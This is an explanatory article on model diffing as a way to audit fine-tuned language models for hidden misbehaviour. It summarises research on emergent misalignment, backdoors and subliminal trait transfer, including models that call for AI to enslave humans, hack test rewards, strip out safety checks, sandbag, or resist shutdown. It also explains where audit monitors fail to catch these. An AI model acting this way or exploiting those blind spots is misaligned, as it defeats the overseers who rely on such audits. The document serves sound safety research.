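# Model diffing for auditing fine-tuned language models

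## What a model diff is and what an auditor does with it

Model diffing means comparing two language models to find out how they differ. Usually one is an existing model (the base model) and the other is a fine-tune, which a developer makes by training the base model further on a smaller dataset. The comparison may cover the models' weights, the intermediate values they compute on the same text, or their outputs. Auditors use it to look for undisclosed behaviour that the extra training introduced, such as a hidden trigger, a missing refusal, or emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour after training on narrow bad data.

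Model diffing takes its name from software, where a programmer reviewing an update to a million lines of code reads only the fifty lines that changed (Anthropic, *A “diff” tool for AI*, 2026). Researchers were comparing neural networks before the name existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, traces work from 2015 onwards that used correlation measures to test whether separately trained networks arrive at similar internal representations. Model diffing aims more specifically to identify the concrete features that a particular round of training added, strengthened or put to new use. Most work so far has compared a base model with its own fine-tune, according to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), which extends model diffing to models of unrelated design.

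A developer may audit its own next release. OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic in April 2025, and Anthropic suggests that diffing it against the previous version might have flagged this before release, though nobody has run that test. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service has to judge models that its customers trained on their own data. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that people also build products on models they didn't train, downloaded from public repositories, which gives attackers an opportunity. A developer has the training data and every intermediate version of its model, while someone who downloads a model has only the weights and sometimes the base model.

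### What fine-tuning changes

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, most of them in matrices. The model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Training adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable, and fine-tuning continues this process from the weights of a base model. Here "base model" means any model that fine-tuning starts from, including one already trained to chat.

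Full fine-tuning can alter every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper method that freezes the original matrix and learns a small correction to it:

W_tuned = W_base + (α/r) · B · A

B is a tall matrix with only r columns, A is a wide matrix with only r rows, and α is a fixed scaling number. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses r = 16 for most of its test models. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, B and A together then hold 131,072, less than one per cent as many.

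Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, expect fine-tuning mostly to reweight behaviour the base model already had, because it takes a small fraction of the computing used to train that model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites supporting evidence from Galichin and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning changes how strongly a model uses its existing features but does not create new ones. If that holds generally, a dangerous fine-tune may only strengthen an existing feature, and an auditor who looks only for new features will miss it.

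### Layers, activations and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. At each token position the model carries a vector of numbers, the activation. It has 3,584 or 4,096 entries in the mid-sized models that Nghiem and colleagues studied. Each layer reads this vector and adds something to it. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, slightly simplified,

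h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ, the attention term brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term transforms what is already at this position. The running sum has a name of its own, the residual stream. After the last layer an output matrix, W_U, converts the vector into one score per vocabulary token, the logit, and a standard function (softmax) converts the logits into probabilities.

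A single entry of an activation rarely means anything on its own because it often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look at directions. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction d in activation space, and the projection d · h (the sum of the entry-by-entry products of d and an activation h) measures how strongly the concept is present. To find such a direction for a trait, researchers take the mean activation on prompts that express the trait, subtract the mean activation on prompts that express its opposite, and scale the result to length 1.

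The hypothesis is only a useful approximation. Barez and colleagues list concepts that models represent in curved or scattered form. They also warn that a direction that controls refusal, for example, may not be the only place where the model represents refusal.

### Weights, activations and outputs

The most direct comparison subtracts the weights, matrix by matrix:

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base

When a vector m enters the matrix, the fine-tuned model adds an extra ΔW · m to the output, so the strongest directions of ΔW indicate what the training taught the model to add. The auditor needs both sets of weights and an identical architecture, but does not need to run either model. This is useful when the bad behaviour appears only in response to a trigger nobody can guess. But ΔW depends on how the weights are arranged as well as on what they compute. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that shuffling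 the hidden units of an MLP, and reordering the surrounding matrices to match, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes ΔW large in every direction.

A second method runs both models on the same prompts and subtracts the mean activations at a chosen layer:

δ_ℓ = mean of h_ℓ(x) in the fine-tune − mean of h_ℓ(x) in the base model, over prompts x

This requires access to the internals of both models and a choice of prompts. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of generic text unrelated to the subject of the fine-tune. Because the differences are averaged, a change that appears on one prompt in a thousand enters the mean at a thousandth of its size.

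Outputs are the third object of comparison. For a token v after a text x, Kocher and colleagues compute

Δ_v(x) = logit of v in the fine-tune − logit of v in the base model

The difference in log-probability is the same number minus a constant that does not depend on v, so both measures rank the tokens identically within one context. The auditor needs the logits and a shared tokenizer (the rule that cuts text into tokens), but not access to weights or activations. If a service returns only text, the auditor can collect many answers from both models and have a third model summarise how they differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that an improved version of this approach performs about as well as a method that reads the internals. Text alone misses the tail of the distribution, the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely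 but that the model still almost never picks.

### Reading the difference

All of these subtractions produce large arrays of numbers, which someone has to turn into a readout people can understand. The simplest way is to project onto a trait direction, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the mean activation on some set of prompts is (2, 1) in the base model and (2, 4) in the fine-tune, and the auditor has a trait direction for flattery, (0.6, 0.8), whose length is 1. The projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 in the base model and 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4 in the fine-tune, an increase of 2.4.

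On these prompts and at this layer, the fine-tune's average state lies further along the direction that separated flattering prompts from their opposites. This does not establish that the fine-tune flatters anyone. The whole shift is (0, 3), with a length of 3, and it has a component of 1.8 at right angles to the flattery direction. If the direction (0, 1) represented medical vocabulary, it would account for the entire shift, and the 2.4 increase in the reading would only reflect the overlap between the two directions. A move from (2, 1) to (6, 1) would also have raised the reading by 2.4, though it is a different change. A shift of any size along (−0.8, 0.6) would have left the reading at 2.0, so a trait monitor cannot detect changes outside its chosen traits.

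The shift of 2.4 also means little without a scale. The typical length of an activation varies about eightyfold among the models that Nghiem and colleagues tested, so they divide each shift by the length of the base model's mean activation. In the example, this gives 2.4 / 2.24, or about 1.07. They also found that harmless fine-tuning can move a model a long way along such axes, so the auditor needs a second comparison to tell whether a shift is suspicious. Ideally, this comparison is with a control fine-tune, a model trained in the same way on similar prompts but with harmless answers.

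The logit lens does not require the auditor to choose a trait in advance. It takes a vector from the middle of the model, applies the output matrix W_U that the model normally uses after the last layer, and ranks the vocabulary by the resulting scores. When the vector is an activation difference or a strong direction of ΔW, the top-ranked tokens may indicate what the fine-tune learned. For example, "whale" might rank near the top for a model with a hidden habit of bringing up whales. The method assumes that the vector's layer encodes concepts in the same way as the last layer, which is often false, especially for early layers. It also shows only what an auditor can decode from the vector, and the model may not use that information.

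A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that breaks an activation into parts. Its encoder converts the activation h into a long list of strengths z, nearly all zero, and its decoder D rebuilds the activation as a sum of dictionary directions weighted by z. In the classic version, training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises using many dictionary entries at once. Each entry is called a latent, and researchers label it by reading the passages on which it is most active. Barez and colleagues give four to eight times the length of the activation as a standard dictionary size for middle layers, and some common designs allow only 32 to 150 latents to be active at a time. For a diff, the auditor encodes the activations of both models and ranks the latents by how much their average strength changed. A variant called a crosscoder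 learns one dictionary on two models together. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an old feature, which may make it look new, so Barez and colleagues treat any latent that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis.

Steering is the usual way to test such a hypothesis. While the model generates text, the researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction v to the activations h, giving h + αv, with α positive to amplify the feature and negative to suppress it. If suppressing a supposed censorship feature consistently makes the answers less censored, that is evidence that the feature helps cause the censorship and doesn't just correlate with it. The behaviour may still have other causes elsewhere in the network.

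### The auditor's problem

In the audits covered here, the auditor has a suspect model and something to compare it with, but no particular fault to test for. The auditor does not know which behaviour changed or whether any of the changes were harmful. Standard evaluations are of limited help because, as Kempf and colleagues put it, they cover the capabilities and dispositions that their designers had in mind. Auditing contests suggest how difficult such audits are. In one, described by Kocher and colleagues, teams had to uncover 52 hidden biases, and some failed after tens of hours of researcher time. In another, auditors received five models, two that deliberately underperformed on certain tasks and three harmless decoys, and classified only one of the five correctly.

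A diff narrows the search, but most of the differences it finds are harmless. It can surface thousands of features, and Anthropic cautions that only a small fraction of them may matter for safety. In Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an AI agent questioned a base model side by side with a fine-tune that other researchers had trained to assume that its user is a woman. The agent reported that the fine-tune gave shorter answers, used less formatting and no longer identified itself as an AI in safety-critical contexts. Several of these differences held up on spot checks, but the agent missed the planted behaviour. The researchers reasonably blame the test model's side effects more than the agent, but an auditor investigating a real suspect model would still have filed an accurate report that left out the planted behaviour.

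Two numbers describe how often an audit goes wrong. The false alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of harmless cases that the audit flags, and the miss rate (or false negative rate) is the share of harmful cases that it fails to flag. Measuring either rate requires a rule that turns a readout into a yes or a no. Many diffing methods have no such rule and produce a ranked list that the reader must judge. Measuring the miss rate also requires models whose bad behaviour is known, so researchers plant bad behaviour in models called model organisms, such as the 56 models in the public test set AuditBench.

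When harmful models are rare, most flags can be wrong even if error rates are low. If a service screens 1,000 fine-tunes, 10 of them harmful, with a false alarm rate and a miss rate of 2 per cent each, it will probably catch all or nearly all of the harmful ones. It will also flag about 20 of the 990 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its flags will be wrong.

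## Why checking the training data is not enough

Reading the training data can miss problems, even when a company chose the data itself. Developers and fine-tuning services usually have the data, and reading it seems easier than comparing two models. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on examples meant to teach business skills, and found after release that these examples had made the model more dishonest. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt et al., 2026) notes that the examples looked like ordinary training material unrelated to dishonesty. Anthropic left them out when it trained the next model, Opus 4.8.

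Researchers have produced similar side effects in controlled experiments. In some, the data had obvious flaws, but the damage spread surprisingly far. In others, a reviewer could have read every example without finding a fault.

### Emergent misalignment from insecure code

In the best-known experiment, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic requests for programming help. Each answer was code with a security hole, without comment or explanation, and the requests never mentioned security. A reviewer who knew about security would have recognised the bad code and correctly predicted that the fine-tuned model would write more of it. The model wrote insecure code on more than 80 per cent of held-out tasks, which the original GPT-4o rarely did.

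The team then asked eight open questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. An unmodified GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and a similar judge filtered out incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original model never did. In some answers the fine-tuned model said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it praised Nazi ideology or gave illegal advice. The team had selected the questions for this purpose, so the 20 per cent figure does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

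Three control models help locate the cause. One was fine-tuned on secure code, another on the same insecure code but with requests that openly asked for it, for example for teaching, and a third on examples of complying with harmful requests. None became broadly misaligned in the same way. The second control is the most informative for a data reviewer, because its code was identical to the code that caused the misalignment. Betley and colleagues infer that the model generalises from the intent the assistant appears to have in the examples, not only from their content.

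A refusal test is a poor substitute for a wider audit. The third control model complied with harmful requests but otherwise showed little of the broad misalignment. The insecure-code model typically still refused explicitly harmful requests, so an auditor who tested only refusals would probably have passed it.

The effect also occurs with training data that contains no code. The team instructed GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences, then removed the instruction from the data and fine-tuned GPT-4o on 14,927 of the resulting sequences. A reviewer would have seen lists of numbers in which 666 and 911 appeared often. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers, mostly when the question resembled the training format. Control models trained on numbers from an ordinary or "helpful" GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers.

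### What makes the misalignment stronger or weaker

Betley and colleagues found that more capable models were more susceptible. The effect was nearly absent in weaker recent models, and its rate was about 50 per cent in GPT-4.1. When they asked for answers as Python code, the rate rose in all the insecure-code models, including some that had seemed normal on plain questions. Mixing good examples into the bad data weakens the effect, although misalignment may persist under particular prompts.

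Stopping training early does not easily prevent misalignment. The team tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, every ten training steps. After about 40 steps, the models trained on insecure code began to give more probability to misaligned choices than those trained on secure code. They were still improving at the coding task at that point. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment mostly increases as the training loss falls, meaning as the model gets better at predicting the training answers. When they varied the learning-rate schedule for training on risky financial advice, no run learned the data as well as the others while staying clearly better aligned.

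Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, give this relation a mathematical form. Let p_in be the rate at which a fine-tune shows the trained behaviour in its own domain, and p_out the rate elsewhere. Then, approximately,

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = a + b · Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve (50 per cent becomes 0, and 84 per cent becomes 1). To take invented values, with a = −2 and b = 1, a model that shows the behaviour in 84 per cent of in-domain answers would show it in about 16 per cent of other answers. If weaker training cut the in-domain rate to 50 per cent, the rate elsewhere would drop to about 2 per cent. Changes to the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along one such line, and the line was similar for Qwen models and for Llama, Meta's open family. Fine-tuning only the later layers made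 the line for unsafe behaviour shallower, so the model learned its task with less spillover. A reviewer who has the data but not the training settings therefore lacks part of what determines the outcome.

Most of the early datasets consisted at least partly of text from language models, which leaves open whether human writing has the same effect. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing questions from a chemistry forum with the highest-voted answers in one dataset and the lowest-voted answers in another. Both datasets induced broad misalignment, though the low-voted answers induced more. A reviewer would probably have had no reason to object to the highest-voted answers. Some of the effect may come from forgetting earlier safety training, which Zhang and colleagues say is hard to separate from misalignment learned from the new data.

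Researchers disagree about the explanation. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) links the spread of a behaviour to how the persona evoked by the training context compares with the model's default persona. That would fit the harmless result from training on code for teaching. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object to explaining the effect by treating models like people, and instead look at how similarly the base model internally represents the training data and other inputs. Under either explanation, the outcome depends on the base model as well as the data. Zhang and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. Activations recorded before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation between questions in alignment scores after fine-tuning.

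### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that a customer can damage a model's safety training without meaning to. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass through Alpaca or Dolly, two widely used public sets of general instructions and answers. They sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of replies with the worst score rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent after training on Alpaca and from 4.5 to 23.9 per cent after Dolly. For Llama, it rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent after Alpaca and from 0.6 to 12.1 per cent after Dolly. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse.

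Later models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that complied with almost no harmful requests and fine-tuned them on only 100 benign examples. In the worst case, 85.7 per cent of attacks then succeeded. Fine-tuning on the examples whose training signal conflicted most with safety did about as much damage as fine-tuning on the least conflicting examples or on a random selection. This result counts against an earlier theory that the damage comes from a few outlying, highly conflicting examples, which a reviewer could remove.

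Their explanation is that the model still recognises harmful requests but no longer acts on it. They applied the logit lens after each layer ℓ and computed a margin,

m_ℓ = highest logit of any refusal token − highest logit of any compliance token

In the aligned model, the refusal logits overtake the compliance logits near the last layer. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, the refusal logits still rise through the network, but the compliance logits rise earlier and end up higher. When the researchers swapped activations between the two models, the final layer had the largest effect on which logits ended up higher. Training on a few safety examples restored refusals, as one would expect if the model still recognized harmful requests. An auditor who checked only that the fine-tuned model still represents harmful requests internally would be wrongly reassured.

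The amount of damage is hard to predict from the subject of the data. *SafeTune* (2026) covers 16 combinations of model and training domain, and in 15 of them the fine-tuned model refused less than the original, averaged over seven benchmarks. Training on mathematics data lowered the average refusal rate by 0 to 5.6 percentage points, while training on Dolly lowered it by 26 to 44. A reviewer still can't assume that mathematics data is safe, because *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in two models after training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One of the two was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, a size and family that *SafeTune* also tested.

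Medical fine-tunes are just as inconsistent. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, two medical models scored below the Qwen3 models they came from, 4.50 against 5.60 for the smaller pair and 4.85 against 6.40 for the larger. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that three families of medical fine-tunes had become less safe, but another, UltraMedical, had consistently improved. Even the same dataset may give different results from one run to the next. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found surprisingly large differences in safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. This may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

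### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model passes a trait to a "student" model through data that does not mention the trait. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues followed their procedure with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They gave the teacher a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that told it to love a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000. The student trained on these replies without seeing the system prompt. The team then asked it 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, and sampled 100 answers to each.

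Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4 per cent, and in up to 97.9 per cent with a different system prompt. A reviewer checking the training data would have seen only numbers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models also pick up related traits, which fall into clusters, so a student may acquire a trait that its teacher did not have.

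Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally fails unless teacher and student share a base model. In the experiments with animals, the two were the same model apart from the teacher's system prompt. They also gave a mathematical reason. If both models start from the same weights, a small enough training step that makes the student imitate the teacher on any text also moves the student towards the teacher in general. The signal is therefore specific to that model, and neither a human reader nor an unrelated model screening the data would recognise it. Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to the tokens where teacher and student would have made different predictions, and the effect disappeared when they excluded those tokens from training. Finding these tokens requires both models as well as the data.

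Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It was weak at very low and very high LoRA ranks (the r in the LoRA formula) and vanished when they trained all the weights. Some animals never transferred, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect. The effect also depended on the system prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with its training prompt did so in 12.9 per cent without it.

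These limits are less reassuring for a fine-tuning service than for someone who trains a model in full. LoRA is common, and a customer may well deploy a model with the same system prompt used in training. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public. Recording which model generated a dataset is a practical precaution, since a reader cannot tell this from the numbers.

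### Innocent examples that add up

A dataset can also imply something that no single example mentions. Betley and others reported several cases in 2025, which they called weird generalisation. In one, they fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species, which a reviewer would have seen as old-fashioned ornithology. The model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, even on subjects unrelated to birds, and named the telegraph as a major recent invention. Another dataset contained 90 biographical details that matched Adolf Hitler, each harmless and insufficient on its own to identify him. The model fine-tuned on it adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

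The same researchers described inductive backdoors. In an ordinary backdoor, the training data contains examples of the trigger together with the hidden behaviour, so a thorough search might find them. In an inductive backdoor, the model works out both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising. For example, the researchers trained one model on the benevolent goals of the robot in *Terminator 2*. The training data contained nothing hostile for a reviewer to find, but the model adopted hostile goals when it was told that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, in which the robot is a killer.

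Ye and colleagues tested how well people predict such effects. They assembled 6,575 small datasets, each of which raised the rate of at least one of eight behaviours in a small Qwen model. One dataset consisted of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it answered criticism with repeated apologies. The team showed machine learning researchers samples from 64 of the datasets and asked which of the eight behaviours each dataset would produce. In 63 per cent of trials, the 21 participants who passed an attention check named a behaviour that the dataset did produce. Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, because many datasets produced several behaviours. Participants named the behaviour that the dataset was meant to produce in 21 per cent of trials, against 12.5 per cent for guessing.

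Choosing from a list made these participants' task easier than a real reviewer's, but they spent a median of only 2.6 minutes on each dataset, and a professional review might do better. The datasets are small and synthetic, many of the effects are modest, and some disappear when the team repeats the training. About 72 per cent of the datasets affected all five other models the team tried, but this fell to 53 per cent for datasets whose effects none of three AI reviewers had guessed, so the side effects that are hardest to foresee may also be less consistent across models.

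### What data review does catch

Data review works well against crude attacks. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 openly harmful requests and answers, and their GPT-4 judge gave every example the worst score. The result depended on the judge, since three automatic moderation tools of the time flagged only 4 to 17 per cent of the requests and 17 to 27 per cent of the answers. People can also disguise harmful training data so that even a capable judge passes it.

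AI reviewers also anticipate side effects better than people do. On the 64 datasets in the study by Ye and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was right in 86 per cent of trials. This somewhat overstates its ability, because it named the intended behaviour in only 57 per cent of trials. When it did not, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets happened to induce. In a separate test without a list to choose from, Claude Opus 4.8 made four guesses per dataset, and for about four-fifths of the full collection at least one guess matched the real effect to some degree. This would be a noisy screening method, because it predicts four side effects for every dataset, including harmless ones.

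Most fine-tunes probably do not need such a warning. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) compared 213 public fine-tunes of two models with their base models on 1,523 safety prompts. In a given category, such as fraud or cyberattacks, some became riskier and others became safer. On fine-tunes set aside for testing, always choosing the most common label was right in 65 per cent of cases for one base model and 54 per cent for the other. That label was almost certainly "largely unchanged", because this method scored the same when the researchers divided "safer" and "riskier" into finer grades.

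Suspicious data can also be harmless. A service that rejected every dataset with insecure code would have stopped the fine-tune that made GPT-4o misaligned. It would also have rejected the version that presented the same code as teaching material, which did not have that effect.

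## Persona latents behind emergent misalignment

A model's activations may show how a fine-tune will behave when the training data does not. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad data. They linked the model's emergent misalignment to ten latents of a sparse autoencoder. The most influential latent responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. The researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain, so their success does not show whether an auditor could find a fault that nobody has noticed.

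### From 2.1 million latents to ten

To create misaligned models, the team used insecure code as well as bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight domains, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and generated correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers for each domain. Training on wrong answers from any domain made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. The subtly wrong answers, which a reviewer is more likely to miss, had a slightly stronger effect than the obviously wrong ones.

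The misalignment evaluation used 44 prompts from Betley and colleagues, on subjects ranging from hangovers to political beliefs. A GPT-4o grader counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

The SAE had 2.1 million latents, of which 64 could be active at any token. The team trained it on middle-layer activations from the GPT-4o base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, because they expected the concepts that govern how a model generalises to form during pretraining. They then applied the SAE, unchanged, to the chat model before and after fine-tuning. They ranked the latents by how much their mean activation rose on the 44 conversations, leaving out the system prompt and averaging over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000 as candidates. Latents are numbered by rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest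 increase.

To find out which candidate latents caused misalignment, the team steered the original GPT-4o with each one, at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation, and graded the answers. They took the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment and tried each at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75. Strong steering makes a model's text incoherent, so they compared the latents at the highest strength that kept incoherent answers to 10 per cent or less. Adding the ten latents that remained made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them made the misaligned models less misaligned.

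### A toxic character and several sarcastic ones

To interpret the ten latents, the team read the passages that most activated each one, with help from OpenAI's o3 model, and applied the logit lens to the latents' directions. Latent #10 had the strongest effect on misalignment. In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and its top tokens include "killing", "attackers" and "executions". When the team steered GPT-4o with this latent and offered it one wish, the model wished for unlimited control over everyone's lives.

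They called this latent the "toxic persona" because it seems to track a kind of character more than a subject. One test used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to break its rules. Some jailbreaks assign the model a lawless character to play, while others use a pretext such as historical research. A randomly chosen jailbreak of the first kind activated latent #10 more strongly than a randomly chosen ordinary instruction 96 per cent of the time, and more strongly than a randomly chosen jailbreak of another kind 93 per cent of the time.

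Three of the other latents respond to sarcasm: #89 to long passages of sarcastically bad advice, #31 to sarcastic reported speech, and #55 to sarcastic characters in fiction. Three more are loosely related, with labels such as "what not to do" and "scathing review". The last three concern fiction and first-person narrative.

The latents also differ in their effects. Steering with #10 made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with #31 could produce factual errors. Obviously wrong training data tended to raise #31 and #55, and the resulting models gave more absurd answers. Subtly wrong data tended to raise #249, which the team labelled "understatement". Latent activations therefore give some idea of how a model will misbehave, although no fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single latent.

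### Why training would strengthen a character

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters during pretraining, because it has to predict what all kinds of people write. When it trains on bad advice, strengthening a character who would give such advice is an easy way to make the training answers more probable. The character's other habits then also appear in the model's answers to questions unrelated to the training data.

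They tested part of this directly by steering the original GPT-4o with latent #10, without any training. This lowered the model's loss on every dataset of wrong advice and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice. Strengthening the latent would therefore immediately reduce the loss when fine-tuning on wrong advice.

Reinforcement learning provides less direct support. The team trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and it also became misaligned. Because a reward is a single number, which holds far less information than a written answer, they infer that the model already had a representation of the trait. In its reasoning, the misaligned o3-mini sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona or to "AntiGPT", a character from well-known jailbreaks.

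*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2026) offers a simpler explanation that doesn't involve personas. A model packs many features into a limited number of dimensions, so their directions overlap, and strengthening one feature partly strengthens its neighbours. In the Gemma, Llama and gpt-oss models tested, the SAE latents associated with misalignment-inducing data were closer to those for harmful behaviour than latents from harmless data were. Removing the training samples nearest to the toxic latents reduced misalignment by 34.5 per cent, more than removing random samples or samples chosen by a language model. This result is also compatible with the persona account, since a toxic persona may be a cluster of neighbouring features.

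### Warnings before the behaviour appears

Auditors might be able to use these latents to detect a bad fine-tune. In OpenAI's experiments, the increase in latent #10's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the bad-advice and code datasets. For the most relevant latents, activations on a single prompt were enough to classify models accurately. But OpenAI had chosen and numbered the latents using nine of the same misaligned models, so these results don't measure how often the method would raise false alarms or miss misaligned models among new fine-tunes.

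Two experiments suggest that the latent can also give early warning of misalignment. In the first, the team mixed good and bad examples in datasets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice was subtly wrong, or 75 per cent of the code was insecure. The activation of latent #10 had already risen substantially at 5 per cent bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

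In the second, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of reward hacking, in this case cheating on programming tasks by altering, skipping or hard-coding the tests. The model scored 0 per cent on the 44 prompts, but latent #10 rose more than in a control model trained on honest solutions, though less than in the models trained on bad advice. Further tests showed that the reward-hacking model had indeed become worse. It more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have, and more often removed safety checks that stood in the way of a goal.

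An auditor who saw only the rise in latent #10 would have known to investigate further, but not what to look for. Steering with this latent increased the removal of safety checks, but not the deception about tools. When the team repeated the diff with prompts aimed at the new behaviours, they found a separate latent for deception and another for descriptions of crimes.

The latent also missed one set of models with high misalignment scores. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written material, such as vulnerable code from public repositories and wrong answers to mathematics problems, some models became moderately to highly misaligned and incoherent, but latent #10 stayed low. Harmless human data had nearly the same effect. The team thinks this is a different phenomenon, in which garbled answers are sometimes malicious. Misalignment fell below 1 per cent when they excluded highly incoherent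 models. Even so, an auditor watching only latent #10 would have seen little sign of a problem.

False alarms are also possible. In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) found similar latents in small Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Switching off ten selected latents in each model reduced misalignment considerably but did not eliminate it. In Llama, however, activation of the same ten latents also rose surprisingly far after training on good medical advice, though less than after bad advice. An auditor who compared a fine-tuned model only with its base model could mistake that rise for a sign of misalignment.

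SAEs can also be poor detectors. Nghiem and colleagues built monitors that start from named traits, and found that the SAE-based monitors they tried for comparison missed 31.8 to 41.9 per cent of dangerous checkpoints. One of these SAEs had only 256 latents, so the result is weak evidence about a dictionary of OpenAI's size, which few auditors could afford to train.

### Reversing the change

Wang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment is easy to suppress with further training. They trained the GPT-4o model that had been fine-tuned on insecure code for 35 more steps, with four examples per step. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1 per cent when the new examples were secure code, and to 0.5 per cent when they were correct health advice. On a broader set of tests, some scores fell more slowly and did not fully return to normal within 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also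 remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

Latent #10 fell during this repair, but it did not return to its original level after training on health advice. A diff could therefore still show a trace of the earlier training even when results on the standard misalignment test looked almost normal.

Ranking latents by how much they increased misses the ones that fine-tuning weakened. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined the 1,000 latents that had fallen most. The latent with the largest drop is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn and on text resembling ChatGPT's usual explanatory tone. Strengthening this latent alone brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models.

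Weakening many of these latents in the original GPT-4o did little to make it misaligned, whereas strengthening the toxic and sarcastic latents did make it misaligned, and weakening them in the misaligned models reduced the misalignment. OpenAI therefore describes the first group as protective and the second as drivers of misalignment. An auditor who reads only the top of the ranking would miss the protective latents.

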